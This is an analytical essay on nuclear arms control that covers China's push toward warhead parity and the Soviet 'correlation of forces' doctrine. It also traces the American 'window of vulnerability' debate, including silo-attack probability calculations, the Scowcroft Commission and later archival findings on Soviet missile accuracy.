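An article in the Hindustan Times, *Nuclear-arms control is on hold until China catches up*, argues that China will refuse to negotiate until it reaches parity, and that its first target is the roughly 1,780 warheads that America and Russia each keep ready for use. The Pentagon estimates that China will pass 1,000 warheads by 2030 and reach that target around 2035. If China added 100 a year, it would need until about 2038, so the Pentagon is assuming that production speeds up. Even then, China would match America and Russia only in warheads ready for use, since each also keeps more than 3,000 in storage.

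Russia wants any future reductions to take account of the combined Western arsenal, including British and French weapons. Alexei Meshkov, a senior member of the upper house of the Russian parliament and a former ambassador to France, told the state news agency TASS in December 2026 that they should. Soviet negotiators made the same demand in 1972.

These demands cannot all be met. Suppose the United States insisted on as many warheads as Russia and China together, and Russia on as many as the United States, Britain and France together. Let *A*, *R* and *C* be the American, Russian and Chinese totals, and *E* the combined British and French total. Then *A* = *R* + *C* and *R* = *A* + *E*, so *A* = *A* + *E* + *C*, which holds only if China, Britain and France have no warheads. Neither Washington nor Moscow has stated its position that exactly, and each could settle for less. But equal ceilings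 for three countries would allow any two of them, combined, twice as many warheads as the third, a problem that Jackson's wording did not have to cover.

Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. In their joint statement, published in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they repeated the old formula that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but the statement contains no ceilings, dates or mention of a treaty. Putin told reporters that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

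The modest steps analysts have suggested since then mostly avoid the question of equality. The first step in the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* is an agreement among the United States, Russia and China to announce missile launches in advance. Russia already has such agreements with the other two, and China voluntarily gave the United States notice of two missile tests into the Pacific, in 2024 and 2026.

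The same article more ambitiously suggests that all three countries voluntarily observe New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Beijing might accept because the limit would be unlikely to restrict China's current force, even with a missile in every launcher. The limit would not count the warheads on any missile, and there would be no inspectors. The article warns that an arrangement without formal verification could become unstable.

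## The correlation of forces and equal security

Soviet negotiators accepted equal totals of long-range weapons at Vladivostok, but they held that a fair agreement also had to allow for geography, allies and American weapons based near Soviet borders. They called this equal security, and according to *Negotiating Primacy*, their slogan until they walked out of the START talks in December 1983 was "equality and equal security". The demand fitted a broader Soviet way of judging the balance, the correlation of forces (*sootnoshenie sil*), which covered economies, governments and political movements as well as weapons.

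### What Soviet writers compared

Deane (1976), in *The Soviet Concept of the "Correlation of Forces"*, a study for the Pentagon, found Russian socialists using the phrase in 1903, before the Soviet state existed. Lenin relied on it in January 1918, when the Bolsheviks had to decide whether to accept Germany's peace terms or fight a revolutionary war. He argued that the peasants would not fight, and that to ignore this "objective correlation of class forces" would be "a fatal blunder". The party leaders voted against him, the Germans attacked, and the Bolsheviks then accepted harsh terms.

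Soviet writers distinguished the correlation of forces from the Western "balance of power", which they thought favoured the status quo. They expected the correlation to keep shifting until socialism had won. American translators sometimes rendered the Soviet phrase as "balance of power", so someone reading only the translation could miss that the author was describing a contest.

In 1974 G. Shakhnazarov listed the factors in *Kommunist*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal:

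| Group | What an analyst should compare |
|---|---|
| Economic | Output per head, productivity, growth, industrial production, skills, science |
| Military | Number and quality of weapons, firepower, morale, training of commanders, doctrine |
| Political | Breadth of support for the government, speed of decision, backing for its policies |
| International movements | Size, influence among the population, unity |

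The SALT ceilings covered only part of one entry on the list, the number of weapons. Shakhnazarov thought the list worked well enough for a single region or a short forecast, but he found it hard even to say how many factors there were for the world as a whole. He called countries and parties that had not chosen a side "wandering" values. Deane suggested Egypt and the liberal parties of the West as examples.

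Deane concluded that Soviet leaders judged the worldwide correlation of forces largely by "feel". They announced their judgment in speeches and at party congresses, and scholars and officers then explained it. Brezhnev said in June 1974 that the leadership had assessed the overall correlation several years earlier and had seen a chance to transform international relations. Deane could not establish whether an official reassessment had taken place.

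Kanet and Kempton (1985), in *Western Europe in Soviet Global Strategy*, could not work out how the Soviets calculated the correlation of forces. Following Deane, they noted that the weight given to each factor changed with the leader. Stalin stressed military and industrial strength because he expected war. Khrushchev put the economy first, and Brezhnev's government relied more on military power as the 1970s went on.

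### The General Staff's ratio

Soviet officers used almost the same phrase, "correlation of forces and means", for a much narrower calculation that compared the troops and weapons the two sides would have in a planned operation. A commander with 300 tanks facing 100 on the same stretch of front had a ratio of three to one, and could move units until he had the ratio he wanted.

Military researchers also worked out separate ratios for the number of nuclear weapons, their explosive power in equivalent tons of TNT, and their potential for destruction. Pennie's London doctoral thesis, *Analysis of Superpower Nuclear Strategy* (1990), applied a Soviet model of this kind to the forces of 1970 to 1986. It also used data on how many bombers would get through air defences and how many submarines would survive.

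Officers using these ratios still had to choose which unit to count, and the choice mattered because the United States led in warheads and the Soviet Union in delivery vehicles. But they could check each other's arithmetic, and an exercise or a battle might expose a bad estimate, whereas nobody could check the party's judgement of the world in these ways.

### The favourable 1970s

Soviet writers dated major shifts of the correlation of forces in their favour to the 1917 revolution, the aftermath of the Second World War, and about 1969–70, when the Soviet Union reached strategic parity. They reasoned that the United States could no longer expect to get its way by threatening force, so it had to negotiate. This led to détente, the relaxation of tensions that included SALT. A Soviet article in *Translations on USSR Political and Sociological Affairs*, published by the US government's Joint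 Publications Research Service (JPRS), called changes in the correlation of forces the most important precondition of détente.

On this view, parity moved the contest into economics, politics and ideology, where Soviet writers expected to win. The American defeat in Vietnam, the end of the European colonial empires and the Western recession of 1973–75, which they called the worst since the 1930s, seemed to confirm this. Soviet leaders did not think détente prevented them from helping movements abroad. According to the American figures in Deane's study, more than half of the military aid the Soviet Union had promised to poorer countries since 1955 was promised between 1970 and 1974.

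General I. Shavrov, who headed the General Staff's academy, tried to quantify the trend in 1975 by counting 468 wars and smaller military conflicts since 1945 and sorting them by winner. The last column is calculated from his figures.

| Years | Conflicts | Won by "progressive" forces | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–50 | 28 | 13 | 46% |
| 1951–55 | 40 | 26 | 65% |
| 1956–60 | 122 | 60 | 49% |
| 1961–65 | 127 | 66 | 52% |
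| 1966–70 | 106 | 60 | 57% |
| 1971–75 | 45 | 33 | 73% |

The share rises steadily only from the late 1950s, after a sharp fall. Shavrov also counted a conflict as a win if the "reactionary" side merely failed to achieve its aims, so the Soviet total probably includes many stalemates. He decided himself which side was progressive, and he gave a border skirmish as much weight as the Vietnam War.

### The claim for compensation

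When SALT began in 1969, the Soviet delegation wanted to count as strategic any weapon that could reach the other country's territory from where it was based. This would have included what the Americans called forward-based systems, the American fighter-bombers in Europe and Asia and on aircraft carriers. It would have left out the Soviet missiles aimed at Western Europe, because they could not reach the United States.

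Soviet negotiators had a real grievance, since the Soviet Union had no air bases near the United States. A nuclear bomb dropped on Kiev would do the same damage whether the aircraft came from North Dakota or from a carrier in the Mediterranean. The United States answered that its forward-based aircraft defended allies against nearby Soviet forces. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Soviet Vulnerabilities* (1981), the American strategist Colin Gray wrote that America's own long-range weapons had for thirty years offset Soviet superiority in conventional forces around Europe and Asia. By that reasoning, if Moscow could claim extra launchers to compensate for the aircraft, Washington could have claimed some to compensate for Soviet tanks.

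In May 1972 the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semyonov, gave figures for part of the claim. He said the Soviet Union accepted that the United States and its NATO allies could together have 50 modern missile submarines with 800 tubes while the Interim Agreement lasted. The United States had 41 submarines and 656 tubes, which left nine submarines and 144 tubes for Britain and France. He said that if the allies built more, the Soviet Union would claim the right to match them. The United States rejected the statement.

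Semyonov's numbers make the Soviet submarine allowance look less generous. The ceiling of 950 tubes was 45 percent above the American total of 656, but only 19 percent above 800. He also said that the allowance only partly made up for geography, because American submarines could use bases abroad, and he wanted later talks to deal with closing those bases. The 1972 agreement gave the Soviet Union the higher ceiling but did not describe it as compensation.

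At Vladivostok in 1974, Moscow set the claim aside and Washington stopped asking for cuts in heavy missiles. The SALT II protocol's temporary ban on land-based cruise missiles addressed a related Soviet concern. The ban barely constrained NATO, which did not plan to deploy any such missiles in Western Europe until after it expired.

Moscow raised its claim for British and French weapons again in separate talks on medium-range missiles in Europe. In December 1982 Yuri Andropov, who had just succeeded Brezhnev, offered to keep only as many of these missiles in Europe as Britain and France had, which Moscow put at 162, if the United States deployed none of its own. Western governments replied that the British and French forces were independent and that Washington could not bargain with them. Soviet planners also had to prepare for China, a hostile, nuclear-armed neighbour whose arsenal no American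 concession could reduce.

The first Soviet offer in START, made in the summer of 1982, concentrated on new American weapons. According to *Negotiating Primacy*, it would have allowed each side 1,800 delivery vehicles, of which 1,120 could be MIRVed, banned cruise missiles with ranges above 600 kilometres, and limited each side to four to six new missile submarines. In 1985 Moscow again proposed to count American medium-range weapons and forward-based aircraft that could reach Soviet territory. Gorbachev dropped that demand at Reykjavik in October 1986, along with the demand to count British and French missiles in the talks on Europe. The 1987 INF Treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy its medium-range missiles, while Britain and France kept theirs.

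Moscow received little for giving up these claims. START I's equal ceilings did not cover allied forces or forward-based aircraft, and an internal Soviet analysis estimated that the treaty's counting rules would let the United States deploy 8,336 long-range warheads and the Soviet Union 7,380.

### The same factors, read the other way

Gray wrote in September 1981, when many Americans feared that the Soviet Union was about to exploit a lead in land-based missiles. He thought the correlation of forces had moved in Moscow's favour through the 1970s but that the Soviet outlook was bleak. The Soviet Union probably spent well over 15 percent of its output on defence, and its economy was 55 percent the size of the American one. Its Eastern European allies were unreliable, many of its nationalities resented Russian rule, and it faced hostile powers in Europe, Asia and North America. The United States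 could also rearm faster if it chose to. Gray believed Soviet leaders knew most of this and would be cautious.

He was inferring what Soviet leaders thought and cited no Soviet text that said the trend had turned. Some Soviet evidence supports him on the military side. According to *Negotiating Primacy*, Soviet policymakers feared by the late 1970s that new American weapons would return them to nuclear inferiority. They did not publicly describe this as an unfavourable correlation of forces.

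Soviet analysts discussed setbacks in detail but usually without mentioning the correlation of forces. *Military Power in Soviet Strategy Against NATO* argues that they had a political reason for this, since the party's right to rule rested on at least the appearance that the correlation was moving its way. Kanet and Kempton blamed the doctrine itself, because it allowed only for shifts toward socialism. The doctrine had no good way to explain the Sino-Soviet split, which had cost the socialist side its most populous member.

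Lenin's use of the idea suggests that the doctrine was not always so rigid. In 1918 he told a congress of soviets that the international correlation of forces was against them, and gave this as the reason to accept a humiliating peace. In 1947 another party leader, Andrei Zhdanov, announced that the correlation had moved sharply toward socialism, although the United States was far stronger economically and militarily. Khrushchev's 1961 programme promised that the Soviet Union would overtake the richest capitalist country in output per head by 1970. The Soviet Union missed that target, yet Soviet writers dated their next great advance to almost exactly that year.

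Shakhnazarov's list nevertheless included much that the treaties left out. Output per person, popular support and the unity of allies probably mattered more to the Soviet collapse than any gap in launchers. Gray considered many of the same factors as Soviet writers had in the mid-1970s but reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The method had no common unit or agreed weights, so it could not show which of them was right.

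### Planners and the defence industry

In the early 1990s an American contractor, the BDM Corporation, interviewed former Soviet officers, analysts and weapons specialists. Their accounts, summarised by Burr and Savranskaya (2009) in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, suggest that the correlation of forces had little influence on how many missiles the Soviet Union built. Competing design bureaus produced several missiles for the same job, and the defence industry delivered more weapons than the armed forces had requested. When some officials suggested building fewer, industry leaders objected that workers would lose their jobs.

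Officers had reasons to blame the industry, and they were recalling events from years before. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who had commissioned the study, was not entirely convinced that industrialists had determined the size of the force. The interviewees also said that Moscow wanted more land-based missiles because it believed the United States was trying to stay ahead.

Political pressure could affect even the military's calculations. In a 1972 General Staff exercise, an assumed American attack killed 80 million Soviet citizens and destroyed 85 percent of industry. According to The Black Vault, officials never published a summary because they thought it would damage morale, and later models were deliberately designed to understate the destruction.

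The nearest American equivalent to Soviet assessments of the correlation of forces was the work of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which Marshall ran. Its analysts compared weapons, military doctrine, training, alliances and economic strength, and how each was changing over time. Net assessment had no single unit of measurement either, and much of it rested on judgement. But Marshall's analysts wrote mainly for the Secretary of Defense, in secret, and were not bound by an ideology that predicted which side would win, so they could report an American weakness without contradicting their government's claim to rule.

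Kanet and Kempton thought the Soviet approach had the advantage of drawing attention to long-term weaknesses, and that Soviet leaders, unlike American ones, did not suddenly discover gaps that later proved imaginary. The interviews suggest that Soviet officials had illusions too. Almost all of them had believed that the United States was preparing a first strike, even in years when the Soviet Union had more land-based missiles. Part of their evidence was that American silos were close together and relatively poorly protected. The high command concluded that missiles so easy to destroy must be meant for a first strike.

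## The window of vulnerability

By the late 1970s American officials had begun to borrow the Soviet phrase "correlation of forces." Donald Rumsfeld, Ford's last Secretary of Defense, warned in his posture statement for 1978 that Moscow was moving toward a fundamental shift in the "correlation of forces" that would give it leverage over the United States. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) quotes this warning as an example of growing American fear about the nuclear balance.

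The agreed counts gave little support to the idea of a window of vulnerability. The Vladivostok accord set equal totals in 1974, SALT II kept the totals equal in 1979, and the United States still led in warheads. But each camp in the American debate could choose its own measure. Paul Doty, a Harvard professor, remarked in Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* that hawks argued from throw-weight and doves from warheads.

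The launcher ceilings made the worry worse in one respect. They held the number of American silos at 1,054, while the Soviet Union was adding about 500 warheads a year to its ICBMs by the mid-1970s. According to *Negotiating Primacy*, the economist Thomas Schelling, whose work had shaped American thinking about arms control, saw that the 1972 freeze was flawed because a cap on launchers also capped the number of targets an attacker had to hit.

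### The scenario

The fear took the form of a story about how the United States could lose a crisis while it still had thousands of weapons. White House officials called it the Nitze scenario, after its best-known advocate, and it ran roughly as follows:

1. The Soviet Union fires about 210 of its 1,400 ICBMs, aiming two warheads at each American silo, and destroys about 90 percent of the missiles in them.
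2. It avoids American cities, and evacuates or shelters its own people.
3. The president still has submarines and bombers. But submarine missiles are not accurate enough to destroy Soviet silos, and bombers would take hours to arrive, so the targets he can readily destroy are cities.
4. If he attacks Soviet cities, the Soviet Union uses its remaining missiles to destroy American ones.
5. To save perhaps 100 million Americans, he gives in.

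Nitze thought it very unlikely that events would go this far. *The Nitze Scenario* explains that he cared more about how the possibility would affect a crisis, because Soviet leaders would expect the president to back down as Khrushchev had over Cuba in 1962.

Advocates of this view expected the danger to begin in the early 1980s, when the Soviet Union would have enough accurate missiles, and to last until the United States deployed accurate new missiles of its own later in the decade. They called this period the window of vulnerability.

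### Nitze, Team B and the Committee on the Present Danger

Nitze's *Foreign Affairs* article of January 1976 gave a warning and proposed a remedy. The United States would build a large number of cheap shelters and move a smaller number of missiles among them at random, so that an attacker would have to use warheads on empty shelters. The plan would have multiplied the targets without adding missiles. It would also have made the launcher count less reliable, since satellite images could not show which shelters were occupied.

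Later in 1976 George H. W. Bush, as Director of Central Intelligence, authorised a panel of outsiders, which became known as Team B, to examine the same raw intelligence as the government's own analysts. Nitze took part, and Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian, wrote the final report. It accused the intelligence agencies of years of faulty assumptions about Soviet aims. The report leaked to the press shortly after Carter won the presidential election.

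Team B influenced the official estimates that followed, which, according to Podvig, concluded that the Soviet Union rejected American ideas of strategic stability and wanted to be able to "fight, survive, and win a nuclear war". Estimates of missile accuracy changed less at first. The agencies had put the CEP of the first Soviet MIRVed missiles at about 470 metres, and after 1976 they generally assumed about 400.

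The Committee on the Present Danger, a bipartisan group of former officials, took the argument to the public. It took its name from an organisation that had campaigned for higher defence spending in 1950. Ronald Reagan was a member and often cited Nitze in his radio broadcasts. When Carter received Nitze and other members in August 1977, he wrote in his diary that they had insinuated that the country was on the verge of catastrophe.

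The committee's warnings gained force in October 1977, when the Soviet Union began testing improved versions of the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19, several years before American analysts had expected missiles of that quality. Intelligence agencies estimated the missiles' CEP at 220 to 280 metres.

### The arithmetic of a silo attack

The chance that a warhead destroys a silo depends on its accuracy, its yield and the silo's hardness. Hardness is the blast pressure above normal that a silo can withstand, measured in pounds per square inch (psi). Yield and hardness determine the lethal radius, the greatest distance at which the explosion destroys the silo. Bunn and Tsipis (1983), in *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack*, put this radius at roughly 300 metres for a half-megaton warhead, the size on the most accurate Soviet MIRVed missiles, against a Minuteman silo hardened to 2,000 psi.

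If misses scatter evenly around the target, the probability that a single warhead destroys the silo is:

*P* = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius / CEP)²)

When the lethal radius equals the CEP, a warhead has a 50 percent chance of destroying its target, by the definition of CEP. With a lethal radius of 300 metres and a CEP of 280 metres, the ratio is 1.07, and its square is 1.15. Since 0.5^1.15 is 0.45, the warhead has a 55 percent chance. Two independent warheads have an 80 percent chance between them.

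Some missiles also fail. If 85 percent work, each warhead's chance of destroying a silo falls from 55 to 47 percent, and the chance with two warheads falls to 72 percent. This assumes that the two warheads come from different missiles, so that one failed launch does not remove both.

| CEP | One warhead | Two warheads | Two warheads, 85% reliability | Silos left of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 m | 72% | 92% | 85% | about 150 |
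| 280 m | 55% | 80% | 72% | about 285 |
| 370 m | 37% | 60% | 53% | about 475 |

The first two rows cover the range of the American estimates, and the third uses the figure that Soviet documents later gave for the improved SS-18. Increasing the CEP by 150 metres more than triples the number of surviving silos, because the formula squares the CEP.

The popular figure of 90 percent destruction therefore needed favourable assumptions. With two warheads per silo and 85 percent reliability, reaching it would require a CEP of about 195 metres, whereas Bunn and Tsipis used 250 metres. They calculated that two perfectly reliable warheads would destroy a silo 86 percent of the time, the kind of result that alarmed the public. At 75 percent reliability, which they thought more plausible, the figure fell to 72 percent, in line with the 70 to 75 percent that the Joint Chiefs of Staff then cited.

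A silo's vulnerability also depends on its hardness. Leitenberg (2026) explains that a missile of moderate accuracy and yield may threaten a silo built to withstand 300 psi but probably not one hardened to 2,000 psi. The lethal radius shrinks roughly with the cube root of hardness, so the increase would cut it by nearly half. For a half-megaton warhead with a CEP of 370 metres, the chance of destroying the silo would fall from about 80 percent to about 37 percent.

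### What would be left after an exchange

Nitze also compared the forces each side would have left after the attack, which analysts called its residual potential. For throw-weight, this means subtracting what the attacker fires and what the defender loses from their respective totals, then comparing the remainders.

In a hypothetical exchange between only the 308 Soviet SS-18s and the 550 American Minuteman IIIs, the Soviet Union would begin with 2,710 metric tons of throw-weight and the United States with about 630, using the figures recorded under START. That is a ratio of 4.3 to one. If the Soviet Union fired 110 SS-18s, with two warheads for each silo, and destroyed 90 percent of the Minutemen, it would have 1,742 tons left and the United States would have 63. The ratio would rise to about 28 to one, although the Soviet Union would have used more than a third of its missiles.

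Ratios like this become huge when the smaller number is close to zero, and this one leaves out submarines and bombers. In a September 1979 letter to Senator Frank Church, Nitze gave his own estimate of losses across all forces. The United States would lose about 90 percent of its ICBMs, 35 percent of its submarine missiles and 50 percent of its bombers. The Soviet Union would use about 35 percent of its ICBM warheads, less than 20 percent of its submarine missiles and no bombers. The table applies these percentages to Harold Brown's warhead estimates for 1980.

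| Warheads | US before | US after | Soviet before | Soviet after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 2,200 | 220 | 4,500 | 2,900 |
| Submarine missiles | 4,600 | 3,000 | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| Bombers | 2,400 | 1,200 | 300 | 300 |
| Total | 9,200 | about 4,400 | 6,000 | about 4,200 |

After the war Nitze imagined, the two countries would have had almost equal numbers of warheads. Nitze could answer that most of the surviving American weapons could not destroy silos quickly, and that the balance would be worse by 1985. But which side was ahead still depended on the unit of measurement, as it had before the hypothetical war.

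American intelligence adopted measures of this kind around 1976–77 and dropped them in 1981. A 1978 estimate projected that by 1988 about 670 Soviet silos would survive an attack with two warheads per silo, but no more than about 17 of 1,000 American silos would. Leaving only 17 would have required each Soviet warhead to have an 87 percent chance of destroying its target. Even if the warheads never missed, the missiles would have had to be at least 87 percent reliable. Hobson (1991), in *The ICBM Basing Question*, points out that an attacker could reach about 90 percent reliability by quickly reassigning the targets of missiles that failed during launch. Near-perfect accuracy would still have been necessary.

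Forecasts of casualties were at least as uncertain. In July 1976 Nitze told Carter, then a candidate, that by the mid-1980s an American retaliation might kill only 4.5 percent of the Soviet population. Other advisers at the meeting objected that his assumptions about Soviet civil defence and American targeting were doubtful. In its 1972 exercise, the Soviet General Staff had assumed the loss of about a third of the population, though not necessarily after a Soviet first strike.

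### Replies at the time

Many critics accepted that the silos were becoming vulnerable but rejected the conclusions Nitze drew from this. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser under Kennedy and Johnson, wrote to Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's adviser, in September 1978 that the problem was "unpleasantly real" but the scenarios were highly implausible. A 1980 American intelligence estimate supported the second point. It concluded that the submarines and bombers could destroy more than 70 percent of Soviet economic value without the ICBMs.

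The political scientist Robert Jervis disputed the last step of the scenario in June 1980. He argued that having more missiles after an exchange would be useful only if both sides kept sparing cities. As long as the loser could still destroy the winner's population, the surplus would not bring victory.

A Soviet attack on American missile silos would also have killed civilians. Explosions at silos throw up radioactive dust, which the wind carries long distances. *The Effects of Nuclear War* estimated that between 2 million and 20 million Americans would die because they lacked adequate shelter from the fallout. A president who had just lost that many people might not have seen the attack as limited.

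Other critics doubted that a Soviet planner could trust the arithmetic. Bunn and Tsipis argued that attackers and defenders should treat the same uncertainty in opposite ways. An American planner who does not know how accurate Soviet missiles are will sensibly assume they are very accurate, but a Soviet planner considering an attack should allow for their being less accurate. The public debate used the American planner's cautious figures as if Soviet leaders could count on them.

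The formula also assumes that misses centre on the target. A whole group of warheads may instead land off target in the same direction, because of a mapping mistake, an error in the model of the Earth's gravity or a strong wind over the missile field. Bunn and Tsipis found that such a bias hardly matters below about 100 metres, but that a bias of 200 metres would cut one warhead's chance of destroying its target in their example from 63 percent to about 49 percent.

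Random misses average out over thousands of warheads, so their overall effect is predictable. The effect of a bias shared by all the missiles is much less predictable, because firing more of them does not average it out. Neither country tested its missiles often enough to rule out an unpleasant surprise. The United States typically flew 25 to 30 tests when it first deployed an ICBM and then five to ten a year.

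Attacking warheads could also destroy each other, an effect known as fratricide. In the first thousandth of a second, radiation from a 550-kiloton explosion could disable another warhead up to 800 metres away. A minute later the cloud would be 2.5 kilometres in radius, and its violent winds would hold debris in the path of any warhead that followed. If the attacker waited for the air to clear, surviving American missiles would have time to launch. After allowing for all this, Bunn and Tsipis concluded that Soviet leaders could not reasonably be confident of destroying much more than half of the American ICBMs.

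### The Scowcroft Commission

The Carter and Reagan administrations both tried to find a way to base the MX so that it could survive a Soviet attack. The MX, later named Peacekeeper, was a new ICBM with ten accurate warheads. In January 1983 Reagan gave the problem to a commission chaired by Brent Scowcroft. Its senior counsellors included Kissinger, Schlesinger and Brown, who had disagreed about much of this in the 1970s, and all three endorsed its recommendations.

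The President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983) accepted the first step of the scenario, judging that the Soviet Union could probably destroy almost all of the 1,047 remaining American silos with part of its ICBM force. This was more pessimistic than the Joint Chiefs' figure of 70 to 75 percent, although the commission did not limit the attacker to two warheads per silo. A third warhead per silo would raise Bunn and Tsipis's estimate from 72 percent to about 85 percent, if fratricide did not interfere.

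But the commission insisted that the parts of the American force "should be assessed collectively and not in isolation", because attacking one would give warning to another. Missiles from Soviet submarines near the coast could hit bomber bases much sooner than Soviet ICBMs could reach the silos. If Soviet commanders timed all the explosions for the same moment, they would have to launch the ICBMs first, which would give most American bombers on alert time to escape. If they launched everything at once, warheads would hit the bomber bases more than a quarter of an hour before the silos, and Soviet leaders could not be confident that the president would not launch the American ICBMs in that interval.

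The commission also blamed arms control for part of the problem, because limits on launchers had encouraged both countries to build large missiles with many warheads. Such missiles were cheaper per warhead too, since several warheads shared one expensive guidance system. In the long run, the commission wanted the United States to develop a small ICBM with one warhead, so that an attacker could not destroy several warheads with one.

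In the short run, the commission recommended putting the MX into existing silos, the arrangement that had caused the alarm. Two Soviet warheads might then destroy ten American ones. The commission argued that the United States needed to be able to threaten Soviet silos as the Soviets could threaten American ones, and that the MX would encourage Moscow to negotiate. *The Politics of Saving the MX* argued that earlier panels had looked for a technical answer to silo vulnerability, while this one mainly sought a political compromise that would save the missile.

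Reagan endorsed the report on 19 April 1983 and, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, spoke of placing 100 missiles in silos near Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming. In 1990 the United States had 50 of these missiles in silos. Podvig credits the commission with putting the window of vulnerability to rest, which is true of the force as a whole, but the commission did not declare the silos safe.

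### What the Soviet tests had shown

Soviet records eventually answered some of the technical questions. Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry from 1974 to 1990, left papers that went to the Hoover Institution at Stanford University. Podvig used them to compare American estimates with Soviet test results.

| Missiles | American estimate of CEP | Soviet figure |
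|---|---|---|
| First MIRVed types, deployed from 1974 | 470 m, then about 400 m | 650–700 m |
| Improved types, tested from 1977 | 220–280 m | about 350–400 m |

Soviet engineers achieved a CEP of 220 metres only with a later version of the SS-18 and the SS-24, which they deployed from 1987–88. The government decided to develop those missiles only in 1983. American intelligence had begun to correct itself by 1985, when it raised its estimate of the SS-19's CEP from about 220 metres to about 390.

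The Soviet documents give a maximum error, which Podvig divided by 2.3 to obtain the CEP. The tests covered about 6,300 kilometres, but the two countries' ICBM bases were 8,000 to 9,000 kilometres apart, so the missiles might have been less accurate in war than on the test range.

Podvig then recalculated how many Minuteman silos the Soviet force could have destroyed with two warheads per silo. The agencies had reported in 1981 that such an attack would destroy 75 to 80 percent of the silos, rising to 90 percent by the mid-1980s. With the Soviet figures for accuracy and yield, the force barely reached the lower of these levels in 1991. Podvig's model agreed with the official results when he used the American figures, so the difference came from the inputs. His other assumptions favored the attacker, since he ignored fratricide and assumed the silos were hardened to 1,500 psi rather than 2,000.

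He concludes that the window did not exist. He is right about the scenario its advocates described, but by his figures the silos were still vulnerable. At a CEP of 370 metres, two half-megaton warheads per silo would have destroyed between half and 60 percent of them, depending on which estimate of silo hardness is correct. Four per silo would have destroyed more than three quarters, ignoring fratricide, but in 1985 that would have taken 4,000 of the roughly 5,500 warheads on the improved missiles. The Soviet Union could have seriously damaged the Minuteman force, but not with a small fraction of its own force.

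*ICBM vulnerability*, a review of such calculations in the *American Journal of Physics*, concluded that American silos might still be survivable when it was published but would certainly be vulnerable by the mid-1990s, a later date than the alarmists had given.

### The weaker silos

American analysts also overestimated how well Soviet missiles would survive an American attack. Estimates based on a NATO list of targets put the hardness of Soviet silos at 5,000 psi, and in some cases at 15,000 to 25,000. Kataev's papers show that in 1979 only 334 of the 1,398 silos could withstand 1,500 psi. Another 580, about 41 percent, could withstand no more than 150, and most of those only 30. That share was the same in 1985. A plan to bring every silo up to 1,500 psi in the 1990s was apparently never carried out.

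Podvig estimates that about 300 Soviet ICBMs could have survived an American first strike in 1979. American intelligence had put the number at about 650 the year before. Overestimates of American missile losses and of surviving Soviet missiles both skewed any comparison of residual forces in the Soviet Union's favor.

The Soviet Union also stood to lose more warheads in a first strike, since so many of them were on ICBMs. Hobson calculated that around 1990, under assumptions pessimistic for the defender, attacks on the two ICBM forces would have destroyed about 5,000 Soviet warheads and 2,000 American ones. The new American Trident II missile would widen the gap. He estimated that by the mid-1990s five submarines could aim two warheads at every Soviet silo. They could strike Soviet bombers at the same time, which would remove the timing problem that the Scowcroft Commission thought would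 protect the American force.

According to *Negotiating Primacy*, the American debate had narrowed by the late 1970s to the threat that Soviet missiles posed to Minuteman, and successive administrations played down the ability of new American weapons to destroy Soviet silos.

### Data and intentions

The accuracy and reliability of the missiles and the hardness of the silos were questions of fact that American analysts lacked the evidence to settle at the time. Soviet records now provide reasonably good answers. Better data would have made the first step of the scenario much less alarming, but would not have ended the argument, since Bundy and the commission accepted that the silos were vulnerable and still rejected Nitze's conclusion.

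Soviet intentions were harder to establish, and American analysts inferred them largely from the size of the build-up. Podvig thinks they misread the build-up. After a fierce internal debate around 1970, Soviet leaders chose multiple-warhead missiles in hardened silos to have more warheads available for retaliation. They planned for 6,200 to 6,500 ICBM warheads by the early 1980s and no growth after that. American intelligence predicted about 10,000 by 1988. The Soviet Union also spent heavily on mobile missiles and electronics that could survive a nuclear explosion. In 1980 it shelved a guided warhead that would have made its missiles much more accurate.

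Some of the evidence is less reassuring. Engineers resumed work on a guided warhead in 1984, although the Soviet Union never deployed it. Before SALT II, planners had considered an SS-18 with as many as 38 warheads. Nitze told Vance in 1979 that the treaty's limit of ten was not useful, because the Soviets would probably not exceed it before 1985. Podvig calls the limit a success for arms control but concedes that the designers may have dropped the larger versions because they were impractical.

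The interviews with former Soviet officials, which Burr and Savranskaya summarise, are consistent with the documents. A Defence Ministry study of 1968 found that the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first. The Soviet Union nevertheless kept the option of pre-emption, an attack launched on signs that the enemy was about to strike, until Brezhnev renounced it in 1980.

Nitze's scenario also depended on how an American president would behave, and historians cannot learn that from Soviet archives. Nitze saw the invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 as the kind of risk Soviet leaders took once they felt secure in their nuclear strength. A later explanation is that Brezhnev acted because he feared a pro-American government on his border. There is no way to test whether he would have decided differently under a different nuclear balance.

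Part of the dispute was about what would count as losing. In August 1977 Nitze told Brown that a war with 100 million Soviet and 70 million American casualties was distinctly different from one with the numbers reversed, and that the United States would act differently in each case. Brown disagreed, writing to Carter that it was hard to distinguish between catastrophes of that size and that the estimates were immensely uncertain.

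## Metrics weighted for stability and the START II ban on multiple-warhead land missiles

Nitze and Brown argued about which country would be better off after a nuclear war. Other American strategists thought it more useful to ask whether either government would have a reason to fire first in a crisis. Both governments can have such a reason even when their forces are equal by every measure in the treaties.

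Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin made this case in their 1961 book *Strategy and Arms Control*. If missiles are vulnerable, the side that fires first can destroy many of the other's. Each government knows that the other sees this too, so a false alarm could start what Schelling and Halperin called "a war that both sides started". According to *Negotiating Primacy*, they wanted arms control to favour weapons that survive an attack and to limit accurate weapons that could destroy the other side's forces. They also wanted it to limit missile defences, because an attacker could use them to stop its victim's few remaining missiles.

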